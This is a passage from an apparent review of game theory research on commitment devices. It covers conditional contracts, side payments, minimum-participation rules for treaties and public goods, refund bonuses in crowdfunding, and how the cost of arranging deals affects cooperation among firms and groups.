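The couple would avoid the clash if each could say, "I will go to the concert this time if you sign up to the same plan." Such conditional commitments are harder to define than they look. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two retailers that both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

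One solution is to make each commitment respond to the other player's commitment rather than to the resulting action. Each player chooses a commitment device, such as a contract, an advertisement or a lawyer with known instructions, that specifies an action for every device the other player might choose. For instance, two divorcing spouses in a prisoner's dilemma can each hire a lawyer who cooperates only with a lawyer of the same type and is aggressive toward everyone else (dilemma). If either spouse hires a different type, both sides fight, so neither gains by switching.

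Kalai and colleagues proved that such devices can support a wide range of outcomes in any two-player game with finitely many actions. An outcome here is a pair of average payoffs that the players could produce by acting together, possibly with a lottery. If it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure against a hostile opponent, some commitment game has an equilibrium with those payoffs, and each player can still choose to make no commitment. In the couple's game the secure payoff is 0.75, so the fair outcome of 2 each qualifies.

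The players can run the lottery themselves, without an outside referee. Kalai and colleagues describe a contract under which each player submits a sealed number, 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the players carry out one of the two good outcomes. If the numbers differ, they carry out the other. When one player picks at random, a match is exactly 50% likely whatever the other picks, so neither can tilt the result. Under this contract the couple would meet every time and earn 2 each on average.

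A binding lottery can also work where an ordinary coin toss fails, as in the technology market with b_H = 6 and α = 0.5. If both firms bound themselves to the result, each would earn 5 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 3, compared with 2 when both choose H. They would need no compensation, provided they did not mind the risk.

A contract takes effect only if both players sign it, so they must still coordinate on which one to sign. The music fan may sign one that names the concert while the football fan signs one that names the match. Kalai and colleagues find it hard to imagine players choosing the same contract without talking, but consider it fairly likely after cheap talk. The players would then use talk to choose an outcome and the contract to commit to it. Agreement seems more plausible on a lottery that treats both players alike than on a contract that favors one of them.

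### Strict and generous terms

The alternative to a lottery is compensation. In *Emergence of coordination with asymmetric benefits via prior commitment* (2019), Ogbo and Han found that the success of deals depends heavily on how they handle unequal benefits. The fair deal in the technology model is one solution, but a proposer could offer its partner more or less than the fair amount.

Let θ₁ be the compensation that a proposer pays when it takes H, and θ₂ the compensation that it demands when it takes L. Ogbo and colleagues derive a limit on how generous each type of proposer can be:

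θ₁ < (3b − c − 3ε − 2·max(a, d)) / 4

θ₂ > (b − 3c + 3ε + 2·max(a, d)) / 4

These limits come from comparing proposers with honest acceptors, which never pay to arrange a deal and displace the proposers if the terms favor acceptors too much. The cost of arranging a deal and the penalty for breaking it must also meet their own conditions.

The formulas set no limit on strictness. In the model, honest acceptors accept every offer and refusers reject every offer, so no firm looks at the terms before it answers. A real partner would compare the offer with what it could earn by refusing. Since the proposer responds to a refusal by choosing H, the partner could then earn the larger of a and c. Adding this requirement gives a range of workable terms for the two markets with α = 0.5:

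| Market and proposer | Strictest terms a partner would accept | Fair terms | Limit on generosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_H = 3, ε = 0.2, proposer takes H and pays | 0 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| b_H = 3, ε = 0.2, proposer takes L and receives | 1 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| b_H = 6, ε = 1, proposer takes H and pays | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| b_H = 6, ε = 1, proposer takes L and receives | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |

Terms can thus be quite unfair before deals stop working. They also affect which type of proposer does better. If θ₁ + θ₂ is less than b − c, the compensation does not make up for the difference between the roles, and proposers that take H displace those that take L. With fair deals the sum equals b − c, and neither type has an advantage.

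Ogbo and colleagues also simulated many combinations of θ₁ and θ₂ with b_H = 6 and ε = 1. They conclude that proposers should be strict when competition is fierce and more generous when it is weak. But they measured the average payoff of the whole population. Compensation only moves money from one firm to another, so the terms can change that average only by changing how many firms make deals.

When competition is fierce, deals are valuable, and strict terms keep them profitable to propose. When competition is weak (α above 0.583 at this arranging cost), deals do harm. Very generous terms then raise the average by making deals unprofitable to propose, which stops firms from offering them. This result is poor advice for a proposer, which always keeps more under stricter terms as long as its partner still accepts.

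### When players promise payments freely

In the technology model, the procedure is fixed: one firm proposes a complete deal and the other accepts or refuses it. Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (2000; final version 2005) showed that without such a procedure, players may not reach an efficient outcome even when contracts are free and enforceable and everyone knows the payoffs, contrary to what many economists expect. In the paper's model, the players simultaneously make public, binding promises to pay each other amounts that depend on the actions both will take. They then play the game with its payoffs changed by these promises.

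In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, two people can each contribute to a public good. Both earn 2 if both contribute and nothing if neither does. If only one contributes, that person loses 1 and the other earns 4. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.1 for contributing. Each now does better by contributing, whatever the other does. When both contribute, the two payments cancel out and each earns 2.

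But either player can do better by changing their promise. Suppose one player still offers the partner 2.1 if both contribute, but only 1.1 if the partner contributes alone. The partner still does best to contribute, whatever the first player does. The first player now does not contribute, pays 1.1 and keeps 2.9, while the partner is left with 0.1. Together they earn 3 instead of 4. Jackson and Wilkie attribute the inefficiency to players using promises to steer the game to their own advantage, which often differs from what is best for the pair.

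This can also happen in coordination games, even though their good outcomes are already equilibria. Jackson and Wilkie show that side payments can turn a game with efficient equilibria into one with only inefficient ones. In the couple's game, the music fan could promise to pay the football fan 4 if the football fan goes to the concert alone. The concert is then better for the football fan whatever the music fan does, so the music fan goes too, earns 3 and never has to pay.

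The football fan can make the mirror-image promise about the match. Both promises then apply in the same situation, when each has gone to the other's favorite, so they cancel out and the couple is back in the original game. Either could regain the advantage by promising 8, and the other could answer with 12. The bidding has no limit because the winner pays nothing. A meeting is worth only 4 in total, so at least one of them always gets less than 3 and has a reason to promise more.

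The couple has no rule about whose offer counts, but the technology model does. In that model, a deal covers both firms' actions and needs the partner's consent, and when two proposers meet, only one of them arranges it. The order of offers matters too. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, some efficient outcomes survive when two players make binding offers in turn but not when they make promises simultaneously. Jackson and Wilkie suggest that where unrestricted promises fail, people will develop institutions such as limits on the contracts they may write, or binding decisions by a third party.

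### Help promised in advance and help at discretion

In *Stand by Me*, Brandts, Cooper and colleagues (2016) ran an experiment to test whether it matters if compensation is binding. Fixed groups of four played a version of the minimum-effort game for 30 rounds, with each member choosing 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours of effort. One member, the strong player, lost 1 point for each hour of their own effort, and the other three lost 9. Everyone received 200 points a round plus a bonus for each hour of the group's lowest effort.

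For the first ten rounds the bonus was 8 points, too little to make any effort worthwhile for the three weaker players, and by round 10 the minimum effort in every group was zero. The bonus then rose to 14, which made any common effort level an equilibrium. If everyone chose 40 hours, the strong player would earn 720 points a round and the others 400 each, compared with 200 each at zero. But if everyone chose either 0 or 40, choosing 40 would raise a weaker player's expected earnings only if the chance that all the others also chose 40 was above 9/14, or 64%. For the strong player the threshold was 1/14, or 7%.

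In some treatments the strong player could offer help. Each unit lowered the effort cost of all three partners by 1 and raised the strong player's own cost by 3. Two units made everyone's cost 7, so each player would earn 480 at full effort, and the others would need to be 50% likely to join for full effort to be worthwhile. Much like the compensation in a fair deal, help moved income from the player with the better role to the others without changing the total at full effort, but it did not bind anyone to a level of effort.

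The treatments differed in how long the strong player had to stick to a decision about help. The payoffs are averages for rounds 11 to 30, and the last column weights them by the number of players:

| Treatment | Groups | Strong player | Weaker players | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help possible | 20 | 455 | 264 | 312 |
| Help chosen every round | 39 | 350 | 278 | 296 |
| Equal costs imposed | 20 | 350 | 348 | 349 |
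| Help fixed for ten rounds | 20 | 413 | 348 | 364 |

Discretionary help did not improve coordination. The minimum effort was slightly, but not significantly, lower than without help. When strong players had to fix their help for ten rounds, the minimum effort in the last ten rounds was significantly higher than with discretionary help or no help.

The amount of help does not explain the difference. Strong players gave an average of 1.21 units of help when they could change the amount every round and 1.40 when they could not, a gap that was not statistically significant. But those who could change it typically did so six times in 20 rounds, and they tended to cut it when the group was doing well. A cut lowered the partners' minimum effort by almost three times as much as an increase raised it.

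Brandts and colleagues attribute this to overoptimism. Strong players thought they had already taught the group to make high effort, and cut their help before the habit was established. A learning model reproduced the differences between treatments only when it included this mistake. Ten rounds of fixed help gave groups time to settle. Twelve of the 20 groups with fixed help had reached maximum effort by round 20, and in four of these the strong player then cut the help. All four stayed at maximum effort from round 22 to the end.

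Commitment worked less well in a second experiment, where strong players helped by doing some of their partners' work, at the same high cost. In the 14 groups with discretion, the average minimum effort stayed below 5 hours, because strong players withdrew most increases in help after a single round. In the 20 groups with fixed help, it was around 20 hours, about the same as in groups without any help, so commitment only prevented the harm caused by unreliable help.

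In both experiments the researchers imposed the commitment. Brandts and colleagues doubt that strong players would have chosen it themselves, since those who understood its value would probably not have cut their help so early. Over the last ten rounds of the first experiment, strong players averaged 467 points when help was fixed and 377 when it was discretionary, while their weaker partners averaged 377 and 302. Where help was impossible, strong players averaged 476 and their partners 288. Both sides therefore earned more with fixed help than with discretionary help, but only the weaker players earned more with fixed help than with none.

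## Deals in groups and how many must sign

Deals are harder to make in groups, because more people have to agree and each can hope that someone else will arrange the deal. Ogbo and colleagues extended their technology model from two firms to groups of N firms, where every member must consent to a deal.

### The technology game with more than two firms

In the group version, the market has room for a limited number of firms with the better technology, H. This number, μ, is the most firms that can choose H before they crowd one another. If k firms choose H, each of them earns

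- b_H − c_H when k is no more than μ;
- αμb_H / k − c_H when k is greater than μ.

Each firm that chooses L earns b_L − c_L when at least μ firms choose H. When only k < μ firms choose H, the firms that choose L compete with one another, and each earns α(N − μ)b_L / (N − k) − c_L. With two firms and μ = 1, firms that make the same choice each get α/2 of the benefit, compared with α in the two-firm game, so an α of 0.5 here means the same competition as 0.25 in that game.

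Take five firms with μ = 2, α = 0.5, b_H = 6, b_L = 2 and both costs equal to 1:

| Firms choosing H | Each firm with H | Each firm with L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 5 | −0.25 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 |

The group does best when exactly μ firms choose H. The average payoff is then

A = (μ(b_H − c_H) + (N − μ)(b_L − c_L)) / N,

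which is 2.6 here. This outcome is an equilibrium, since no firm gains by switching alone, but the firms still have to settle which two of them get H. If they choose independently and none has a reason to switch, each picks H with a probability of about 71%. Exactly two firms then choose H only 12% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.9.

In a deal, the group agrees on the best mix, and the firms that choose H compensate the others so that everyone gets A. The proposers split the arranging cost ε equally, and acceptors pay none of it. In the fair deal between two firms, by contrast, the compensation also spreads the cost. If any firm refuses, the deal is void and all the proposers choose H.

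### Two limits on the arranging cost

Proposers compete with acceptors, who benefit from the deal without sharing the cost of arranging it. Suppose a group contains k proposers and N − k acceptors that choose H when there is no deal. If there is at least one proposer, the deal goes ahead, and each proposer earns A − ε/k while each acceptor earns A. If there are no proposers, everyone chooses H and earns Π_H(N), the payoff to H when all N firms choose it.

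The test of risk dominance for groups adds up what each strategy earns over every possible mix of the two. For proposers, k runs from 1 to N, and the total is NA − ε(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). For acceptors, k runs from 0 to N − 1, and the total is (N − 1)A + Π_H(N). The proposers' total is at least as large when

ε ≤ (A − Π_H(N)) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N).

The numerator is what a member gains from having a deal. The denominator is the sum of the shares of the cost that a proposer bears when it proposes alone, with one other proposer, and so on. In the example, the limit is 2.4 / 2.283, or 1.05.

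Refusers are much less of a threat. If the others in the group are refusers that choose H, a deal forms only when all N members are proposers, and each then pays ε/N. In every other mix, proposers and refusers alike earn Π_H(N). Proposers therefore pass the test when A − ε/N is at least Π_H(N), or

ε ≤ N(A − Π_H(N)).

This limit is 12 in the example. The limits against acceptors and refusers that choose L without a deal are 1.31 and 58.75. Simulations by Ogbo and colleagues closely matched all four figures.

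When a deal costs between 1.05 and 12, it benefits the group but puts those who arrange it at a disadvantage to those who only accept. At a cost of 5, for example, each member of a group of proposers earns 1.6, compared with 0.2 if everyone chooses H and 0.9 if they choose independently. But acceptors earn more than the proposers they meet, so imitation drives the proposers out. Sharing the cost equally among all signers would raise the highest cost at which proposers can withstand acceptors from 1.05 to 12.

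Larger groups widen the gap. With 50 firms and room for 20 of them to choose H, A and Π_H(N) are the same as before, but the limit against acceptors falls to 0.53 and the limit against refusers rises to 120. Consent also becomes harder to get. If each member independently accepts with 95% probability, all members accept 77% of the time in a group of five but only 8% of the time in a group of 50.

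### When the group needs a mixture

The usefulness of a deal depends on μ. If all five firms can choose H without crowding, each earns the full benefit by doing so, and a deal adds only its cost. The four conditions together give these limits on ε for five firms with α = 0.5:

| Room for H (μ) | Limit on ε when b_H = 6 | Limit on ε when b_H = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | No positive cost works |
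| 2 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.14 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Deals fail at μ = 1 and b_H = 3 because of how proposers react to a refusal. If four proposers meet one refuser that chooses L, the proposers all choose H, crowd one another and lose 0.625 each, while the refuser earns 1.

In the simulations, proposers were most common at intermediate values of μ, particularly in the game with b_H = 3. When μ was 2 and the cost of a deal was low, proposers did well in both games. When μ was 1, they did well only in the game with b_H = 6. When μ was 5, acceptors that choose H dominated at every cost. Deals raised the average payoff whenever μ was below 5, and the increase was larger at low cost and slightly larger at intermediate μ.

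How firms react to a refusal is a weak point of the model even where deals succeed. In the example with b_H = 6, four firms that all choose H after a refusal earn 0.5 each, and any one of them could earn 1 by switching to L. It would usually make more sense for the four to sign their own deal, which requires a rule that lets a deal bind with fewer than N signatures.

### How a minimum-participation rule works

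Under a minimum-participation rule, a deal binds those who signed it only once a set number of members have signed. International treaties often have such a rule. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed at least 55 parties to ratify it, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed at least 11, and the convention protecting the North-East Atlantic needed every negotiating party.

Most research on these rules uses public goods games. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, gave each member of a group of four 20 points to keep or contribute. Every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four, so contributing is good for the group but costs the contributor 0.6 (dilemma). Signing the deal committed a member to contribute all 20. If those who are free to choose contribute nothing, one member's payoffs under three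 different rules are:

| Other members who sign | No minimum: sign / stay out | Minimum of 3: sign / stay out | Minimum of 4: sign / stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| 1 | 16 / 28 | 20 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| 2 | 24 / 36 | 24 / 20 | 20 / 20 |
| 3 | 32 / 44 | 32 / 44 | 32 / 20 |

Without a minimum number of signers, each member always does better by 12 by staying out. The members can bind themselves, but each would rather let the others do it, so the free-rider problem moves from contributing to signing.

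Requiring all four members to sign makes signing a coordination problem. A member can no longer free-ride by staying out, because the deal then fails for everyone. Everyone signing and nobody signing are both equilibria. The choice is easier than in the stag hunt because a member who signs while others refuse loses nothing, so in theory everyone should sign.

When at least three members must sign, each member does best by staying out while the others sign. The three signers then get 24 each and the outsider gets 44. This is an anti-coordination game. If the members are indistinguishable, each signs with probability one half in equilibrium, and three or more sign only 31% of the time.

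A high threshold protects the signers, since they never have to contribute while many others stay out. But it also gives each member a veto, so someone who is confused, spiteful or holding out for better terms can stop a deal that everyone else wants. A lower threshold removes the veto but gives members a reason to stay out.

### How many signatures evolve

Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2017), in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, studied this trade-off with the same evolutionary method as the technology model (dilemma). Each contributor pays c, and the group multiplies the total by r and shares it equally among all N members, with r smaller than N. Proposers differ in how many signatures, F, they require, including their own. If fewer than F members sign, the proposers refuse to play and everyone gets nothing.

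The risk-dominance test against refusers now gives

ε ≤ c(r + F − N − 1) / (1/F + 1/(F + 1) + … + 1/N).

The right-hand side is positive only if F is greater than N + 1 − r, so proposers must require more signatures when the public good is less productive. Proposers also have to survive against free-riders who contribute when someone else has arranged a deal but never arrange one themselves. The limit against these free-riders is c(r − 1) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), whatever the value of F. It has the same form as the limit against acceptors in the technology game, because c(r − 1) is what each member gains when everyone contributes.

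With N = 5 and c = 1, the limits on ε are:

| Signatures required (F) | Against refusers, r = 4 | Against refusers, r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 1.28 | None |
| 4 | 4.44 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Limit against free-riders on the arranging cost, any F | 1.31 | 0.66 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against refusers, but it can let one refuser block a deal that would benefit the other four. At r = 4, four contributors earn 2.2 each before the arranging cost even if the fifth member contributes nothing. A proposer who insists on five signatures gets nothing if one member refuses. Accepting four signatures secures the 2.2, but the refuser gets 3.2, which encourages others to refuse.

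In simulations with groups of five, the most successful F was often below five. It rose when the public good was less productive and when deals cost more to arrange, and it hardly depended on the penalty for breaking the deal. At r = 3 and ε = 0.25, for example, proposers did best by requiring four signatures.

Han and colleagues also let deals last for several rounds and asked how many members must contribute for the proposers to continue. In the same example, proposers could settle for fewer than four contributors when the deal lasted under ten rounds, but they had to insist on four when it lasted more than 40. Members who sign and then contribute nothing have more time to profit when the deal is long.

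When someone refuses an agreement, the others can walk away or pay to restrict the refuser's access to the public good. Han and colleagues compared these responses in an earlier model and found that restriction led to higher contributions, especially in larger groups. Restriction is possible only where the group can keep outsiders away from the benefits.

### Experiments on forming binding groups

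People in laboratory experiments often form binding groups, most of which include everyone. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had fixed groups of four play a dilemma game for 20 rounds. In each round, the members first said whether they were willing to bind themselves to contribute all 20 of their points. Those who were willing learned how many others were too, and then voted on whether to go ahead. The deal took effect only if all of them approved, and it cost them 2 points in total. Outsiders could contribute whatever they liked.

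Each contributed point returned 0.4 points to every group member in one version and 0.65 in the other, so a deal needed at least three signers to be profitable for them in the first version and two in the second. If players cared only about their own earnings, the theory's most precise prediction was that exactly this minimum number would sign and the rest would free-ride.

| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
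|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds with a deal | 43% | about 60% |
| Share of deals that included all four | 83% | 68% |
| Approval when three were willing | 23% | 37% |
| Approval when all four were willing | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution with deals possible | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Average contribution without that option | 5.0 | 12.4 |

Members who were willing to join usually expected all the others to join. When one member stayed out, they mostly rejected the deal, although they would have earned more by accepting it. With a return of 0.4, three signers would have earned 23.3 points each instead of 20, but the outsider could have earned 44. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections mainly to a dislike of such unfairness. Since the groups stayed together for 20 rounds, members may also have rejected partial deals to pressure the holdout.

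Giving groups the option of a deal more than doubled contributions at the lower return. At the higher return, the difference was not statistically significant over the whole experiment, and failed deals may have reduced contributions. In rounds without a deal, members of groups with the option contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had it, although this difference was only marginally significant.

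Gerber and colleagues fixed the minimum in advance and left out the vote. They had 196 subjects play ten rounds in fixed groups of four, with the payoffs in the earlier table and no arranging cost. Some groups needed four signatures and others three. A third set of groups first tried for four and, if that failed, tried again with a minimum of three.

| Minimum | Rounds with a deal | With four signers | With three signers | Average contribution |
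|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 57% | 57% | – | 13.6 |
| Three | 44% | 9% | 35% | 9.3 |
| Four, then three | 53% | 35% | 18% | 12.4 |

Lowering the minimum number of signers did not significantly change how often deals formed, but contributions were significantly lower with a minimum of three than under either of the other rules.

Deals succeeded less often with a minimum of three signers than under unanimity because subjects signed less often when the deal could go ahead without them. If members sign independently, the 57% success rate under unanimity implies that each signs about 87% of the time, while the 44% rate with a minimum of three implies a signing rate of only about 58%. That lower rate also almost exactly accounts for the mix of three-member and four-member deals. It is not far above the equilibrium prediction of 50%, whereas under unanimity everyone was predicted to sign and some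 did not.

Partial deals were far more common here than in Kosfeld and colleagues' groups. Gerber and colleagues take this as evidence that few subjects strongly disliked unequal outcomes. But their subjects could not back out after learning that someone had stayed outside the deal. After a round with a three-member deal, subjects in the groups with a minimum of three were less likely to sign again, which suggests that some regretted signing or at least changed their minds about it.

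Both experiments support deals that include everyone, at least in small groups of equals, even though members often refused to sign. At least one member refused in 43% of the rounds that Gerber and colleagues ran under unanimity, and all four members were willing in only about half of the rounds that Kosfeld and colleagues ran. The results may not carry over to groups of 50 or to members with different stakes, and some real groups will have a member who prefers no deal.

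### Pledges that bind only if enough others pledge

In an assurance contract, people pledge money to a project and pay only if the pledges reach a target. Many crowdfunding sites work this way. This condition removes the risk of paying for a project that falls short of its target, but it does not remove the equilibrium in which everyone expects failure and nobody pledges.

Setting a target does not reliably produce coordination either. In the one-shot experiment in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (2009), groups often failed to coordinate on reaching a minimum project size. The thresholds the experimenters imposed had no effect at best and often made the outcome worse, at several threshold levels and refund rates.

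One remedy is a refund bonus, an extra payment that people who pledged receive if the project fails. Suppose each signer of a failed deal received 1 point in the game that requires at least four signatures. Signing would then earn 32 instead of 20 if the other three signed, and 21 instead of 20 if they did not, so it would be the better choice whatever the others did. If everyone signs for this reason, the deal succeeds and nobody has to pay the bonus. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, extend the argument to contributions of any size. The group funds the project in every equilibrium as long as the promised bonuses total no more than the project's net value.

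Real groups do not always succeed, but refund bonuses help. In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) gave groups of ten subjects two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each member's private value for the project was between 20 and 100, so no one would fund it alone, but the members' combined value averaged about 600. Members could pledge several times and saw each other's pledges as they came in.

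| Contract | Projects | Funded | Average shortfall of failed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 170 | 43.5% | 86 |
| Refund plus 20% bonus on any pledge | 220 | 60.5% | 29 |
| Refund plus 20% bonus on pledges in the first minute | 230 | 67.0% | 50 |

Both bonuses significantly raised the success rate, and the difference between them was not significant. In failed projects, 22% of members pledged nothing when there was no bonus, compared with 8% when there was one. The smaller shortfalls also suggest that the bonuses worked as intended, by removing the outcome in which people give up because they expect others to.

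Bonuses do not determine how the members should divide the 300, and each member would like the others to cover the last part. Some projects may therefore fail, so whoever runs the campaign must expect to pay some bonuses. A failed project cost about 54 experimental dollars when every pledge qualified for a bonus and about 40 when only early pledges did.

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas have since tested bonuses in a setting where holdouts can earn more than those who agree. Tabarrok summarizes the experiment in *Breaking Ground* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution. A project goes ahead only if enough owners agree to sell, as when a developer assembles a building site from separate plots. Owners who accept receive a bonus if too few others do. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had raised the number of sales by 35% and nearly doubled how often enough owners agreed for the project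 to go ahead.

The game that requires at least three signatures has a similar structure. In that game, a 4-point bonus would raise each member's equilibrium chance of signing from 50% to 63%, and the chance of a deal from 31% to 53%.

The crowdfunding and property experiments have thresholds, so they bear more directly on coordination than ordinary public goods games do. In crowdfunding, any set of contributions that just reaches the target is an equilibrium if nobody pays more than the project is worth to them. The property game is an anti-coordination game, in which some owners must sell while others would do better to hold out.

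### When a partial deal is enough

The case for unanimity in public goods games is that outsiders gain at the signers' expense, which doesn't happen in the minimum-effort game. In the 15-player version from Van Huyck and colleagues, again with only efforts 7 and 1, suppose 14 players bind themselves to effort 7. The last player earns 130 by also choosing 7 and 70 by choosing 1, so that player earns more by doing what the signers want.

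With more outsiders, each has to worry about the rest. Choosing 7 is worthwhile for an outsider only if each of the other outsiders is sufficiently likely to choose it:

| Players bound to effort 7 | Required chance for each other outsider |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 12 | 71% |
| 13 | 50% |
| 14 | No other outsiders |

A minimum of 14 signatures would therefore remove each player's veto without giving anyone a reason to stay out. Requiring all 15 still protects against mistakes, since a single outsider who carelessly chose 1 would leave the 14 signers with 10 each. The lower threshold looks better where such mistakes are rare and one of the 15 signatures is hard to get.

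In the technology game, staying out can even be a disadvantage. Suppose four of the five firms in the example with b_H = 6 sign a deal and publicly commit two of their number to H. The fifth firm then earns 1 whether it takes L or becomes the third firm with H. If it takes L, the signers average 3 before the arranging cost. A deal among all five would have given the fifth firm 2.6.

The outsider would do better if it could commit to H first. That would leave room for only one signer to choose H, so the signers would average 2 while the outsider earned 5. A low minimum number of signers gives firms a similar reason to hurry. If the minimum were two, any two firms could sign, take H and earn 5 each, leaving the other three with 1 each.

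In all these cases, exactly two firms end up with H, so the group is fully coordinated and averages 2.6 before the arranging cost. The threshold affects only how the firms divide the proceeds. A unanimity rule in this game protects firms from being left out of a deal, whereas in a public goods game it protects the signers from players who choose not to join.

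## Who pays to arrange the deal, and when the cost is worth it

A deal can be worth far more to a group than the cost ε of arranging it and still never happen, because each member would rather let somebody else arrange it. In the technology model with two firms, deals can stop spreading when ε is only a third of the benefit, and for a group of 50 they can stop when it is less than 1/200 of the benefit.

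### The acceptor's free ride

With b_H = 3 and α = 0.5, two firms earn 3 together if they choose different technologies and 1 if both choose H. A deal is therefore worth b + c − 2a = 2 to the pair. In a fair deal, the compensation makes the partner bear half of ε. Suppose instead that the compensation evens out only the market earnings, so that θ = (b − c) / 2, and the proposer bears all of ε. Each firm then gets V = (b + c) / 2 from a deal before the arranging cost. Two acceptors that meet have no deal, so both choose H and get a. The payoffs to the first firm are:

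| | Partner is a proposer | Partner is an acceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | V − ε/2 | V − ε |
| Acceptor | V | a |

An acceptor that meets a proposer enjoys the deal and pays nothing for it. Proposers pass the test of risk dominance only if their two payoffs add up to more than the acceptors' two, which gives

ε < (b + c − 2a) / 3.

If the acceptor pays half of the cost, the condition becomes ε < b + c − 2a, so deals can spread at any cost below the pair's total gain. If the acceptor pays a share s of up to one half, the conditions that Ogbo and colleagues derived for unequal compensation give a cost limit of (b + c − 2a) / (3 − 4s). In the example, the limit is 0.67 if the proposer pays everything, 1 if the acceptor pays a quarter and 2 if the acceptor pays half.

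When proposers pay the whole cost, deals persist past 0.67. As long as ε is below V − a, which is 1 here, a firm does best to propose if its partner won't and to wait if its partner will. This is another anti-coordination game, and in a large population it produces a stable mixture of proposers and acceptors. The share of proposers is (V − a − ε) / (V − a − ε/2).

| ε | Share of proposers | Pairs that make a deal | Average payoff, proposer pays | Average payoff, cost split equally |
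|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | 99% | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 89% | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 56% | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Free riding does little harm when deals are cheap, because nearly every pair contains at least one proposer. It does the most harm when ε is close to 1. If ε is above 1, no firm will pay for a deal alone, even if it is certain that its partner won't, although the pair would gain from any deal that costs less than 2.

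The most that a pair of firms, or one firm alone, would pay for a deal is lower if firms without a deal would reach the mixed equilibrium, where each earns 0.8, instead of all choosing H. A deal is then worth 1.4 to the pair, and a firm paying the whole cost itself would pay at most 0.7. The lone firm's limit is still half of the pair's because it gets only half of the benefit.

### Why the gap widens in larger groups

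A firm that arranges a deal by itself for N members gets only 1/N of the benefit. In the example with five firms, b_H = 6 and room for two firms to choose H, a deal is worth 2.4 to each member. Sharing its cost raises the limit on ε from 1.05 to 12.

The ratio between the two limits is N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N), which is 3 for two firms and 11.4 for five. It is large because proposing changes a firm's own outcome only when nobody else in the group would propose. Otherwise the deal goes ahead anyway, and the proposer just joins those who pay.

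If the market always has room for 40% of the firms to choose H, the gain per member stays at 2.4 as the group grows. The limits then move apart:

| Firms | Limit on ε, proposers pay | Limit on ε, everyone shares | Chance of a deal at ε = 1, proposers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 | 12 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.82 | 24 | 82% |
| 50 | 0.53 | 120 | 79% |
| 500 | 0.35 | 1,200 | 79% |

The shared limit grows in proportion to group size, because each new member adds 2.4 of benefit and takes a share of the cost. The proposers' limit falls slowly, roughly with the logarithm of group size.

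The last column shows that this fall exaggerates the problem. It gives the chance of a deal in the stable mixture of proposers and acceptors, which the limits leave out. In a group of 50, only about 3% of firms propose in this mixture, but one proposer is enough, so four groups in five get their deal. The loss when nobody proposes grows with the size of the group, and a group of 50 forgoes a gain of 120 because no member would pay a cost of 1.

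With five firms, the chance of a deal is 35% when the cost, ε, is 2. Above 2.4 it is zero, because a lone proposer would do better with no deal. The clearest losses from leaving the cost to proposers are therefore deals that cost between 2.4 and 12. The upper limit falls to about 8.5 if firms without a deal would choose independently and average 0.9 each.

These figures hold ε fixed, but arranging a deal usually takes more work in a larger group. If the arranger has to contact every member separately, cost-sharing works in a group of any size as long as each contact costs less than 2.4. An arranger who pays alone breaks even at 0.48 per contact with five firms and 0.05 with 50. If every pair of members has to negotiate, the limit under cost-sharing also falls as the group grows, from 1.2 per pair with five firms to about 0.1 with 50. Cost-sharing prevents free riding, but the deal still stops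 being worthwhile in a large enough group if its total cost grows faster than its total benefit.

### Sharing the cost or using a central arranger

The members can write the cost into the deal, as two firms do in a fair deal, so that everyone who signs reimburses the proposer for an equal share. The proposer still has to advance the money and depends on the others to pay it back.

A third party can instead arrange the deal and charge everyone who joins. *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2017) compares this system with one in which proposers pay. It uses the same public goods game, a social dilemma, as Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, with contributions of c and a multiplier of r. A central authority asks all members to commit to contributing. If at least F of the N members accept, those who accepted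 split the cost of arranging the deal, ε, equally, and any of them who then fail to contribute pay a fine. If fewer accept, there is no deal and everyone plays the ordinary game.

In this system, nobody can accept the deal and leave the cost to others. A member who wants to avoid the cost has to refuse, and a refusal can sink the whole deal if F is high. Members who sign and contribute are risk dominant against all the other strategies in the model if the fine is large enough and

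ε ≤ c(min(F, r) + F − N − 1) / (1/F + 1/(F + 1) + … + 1/N).

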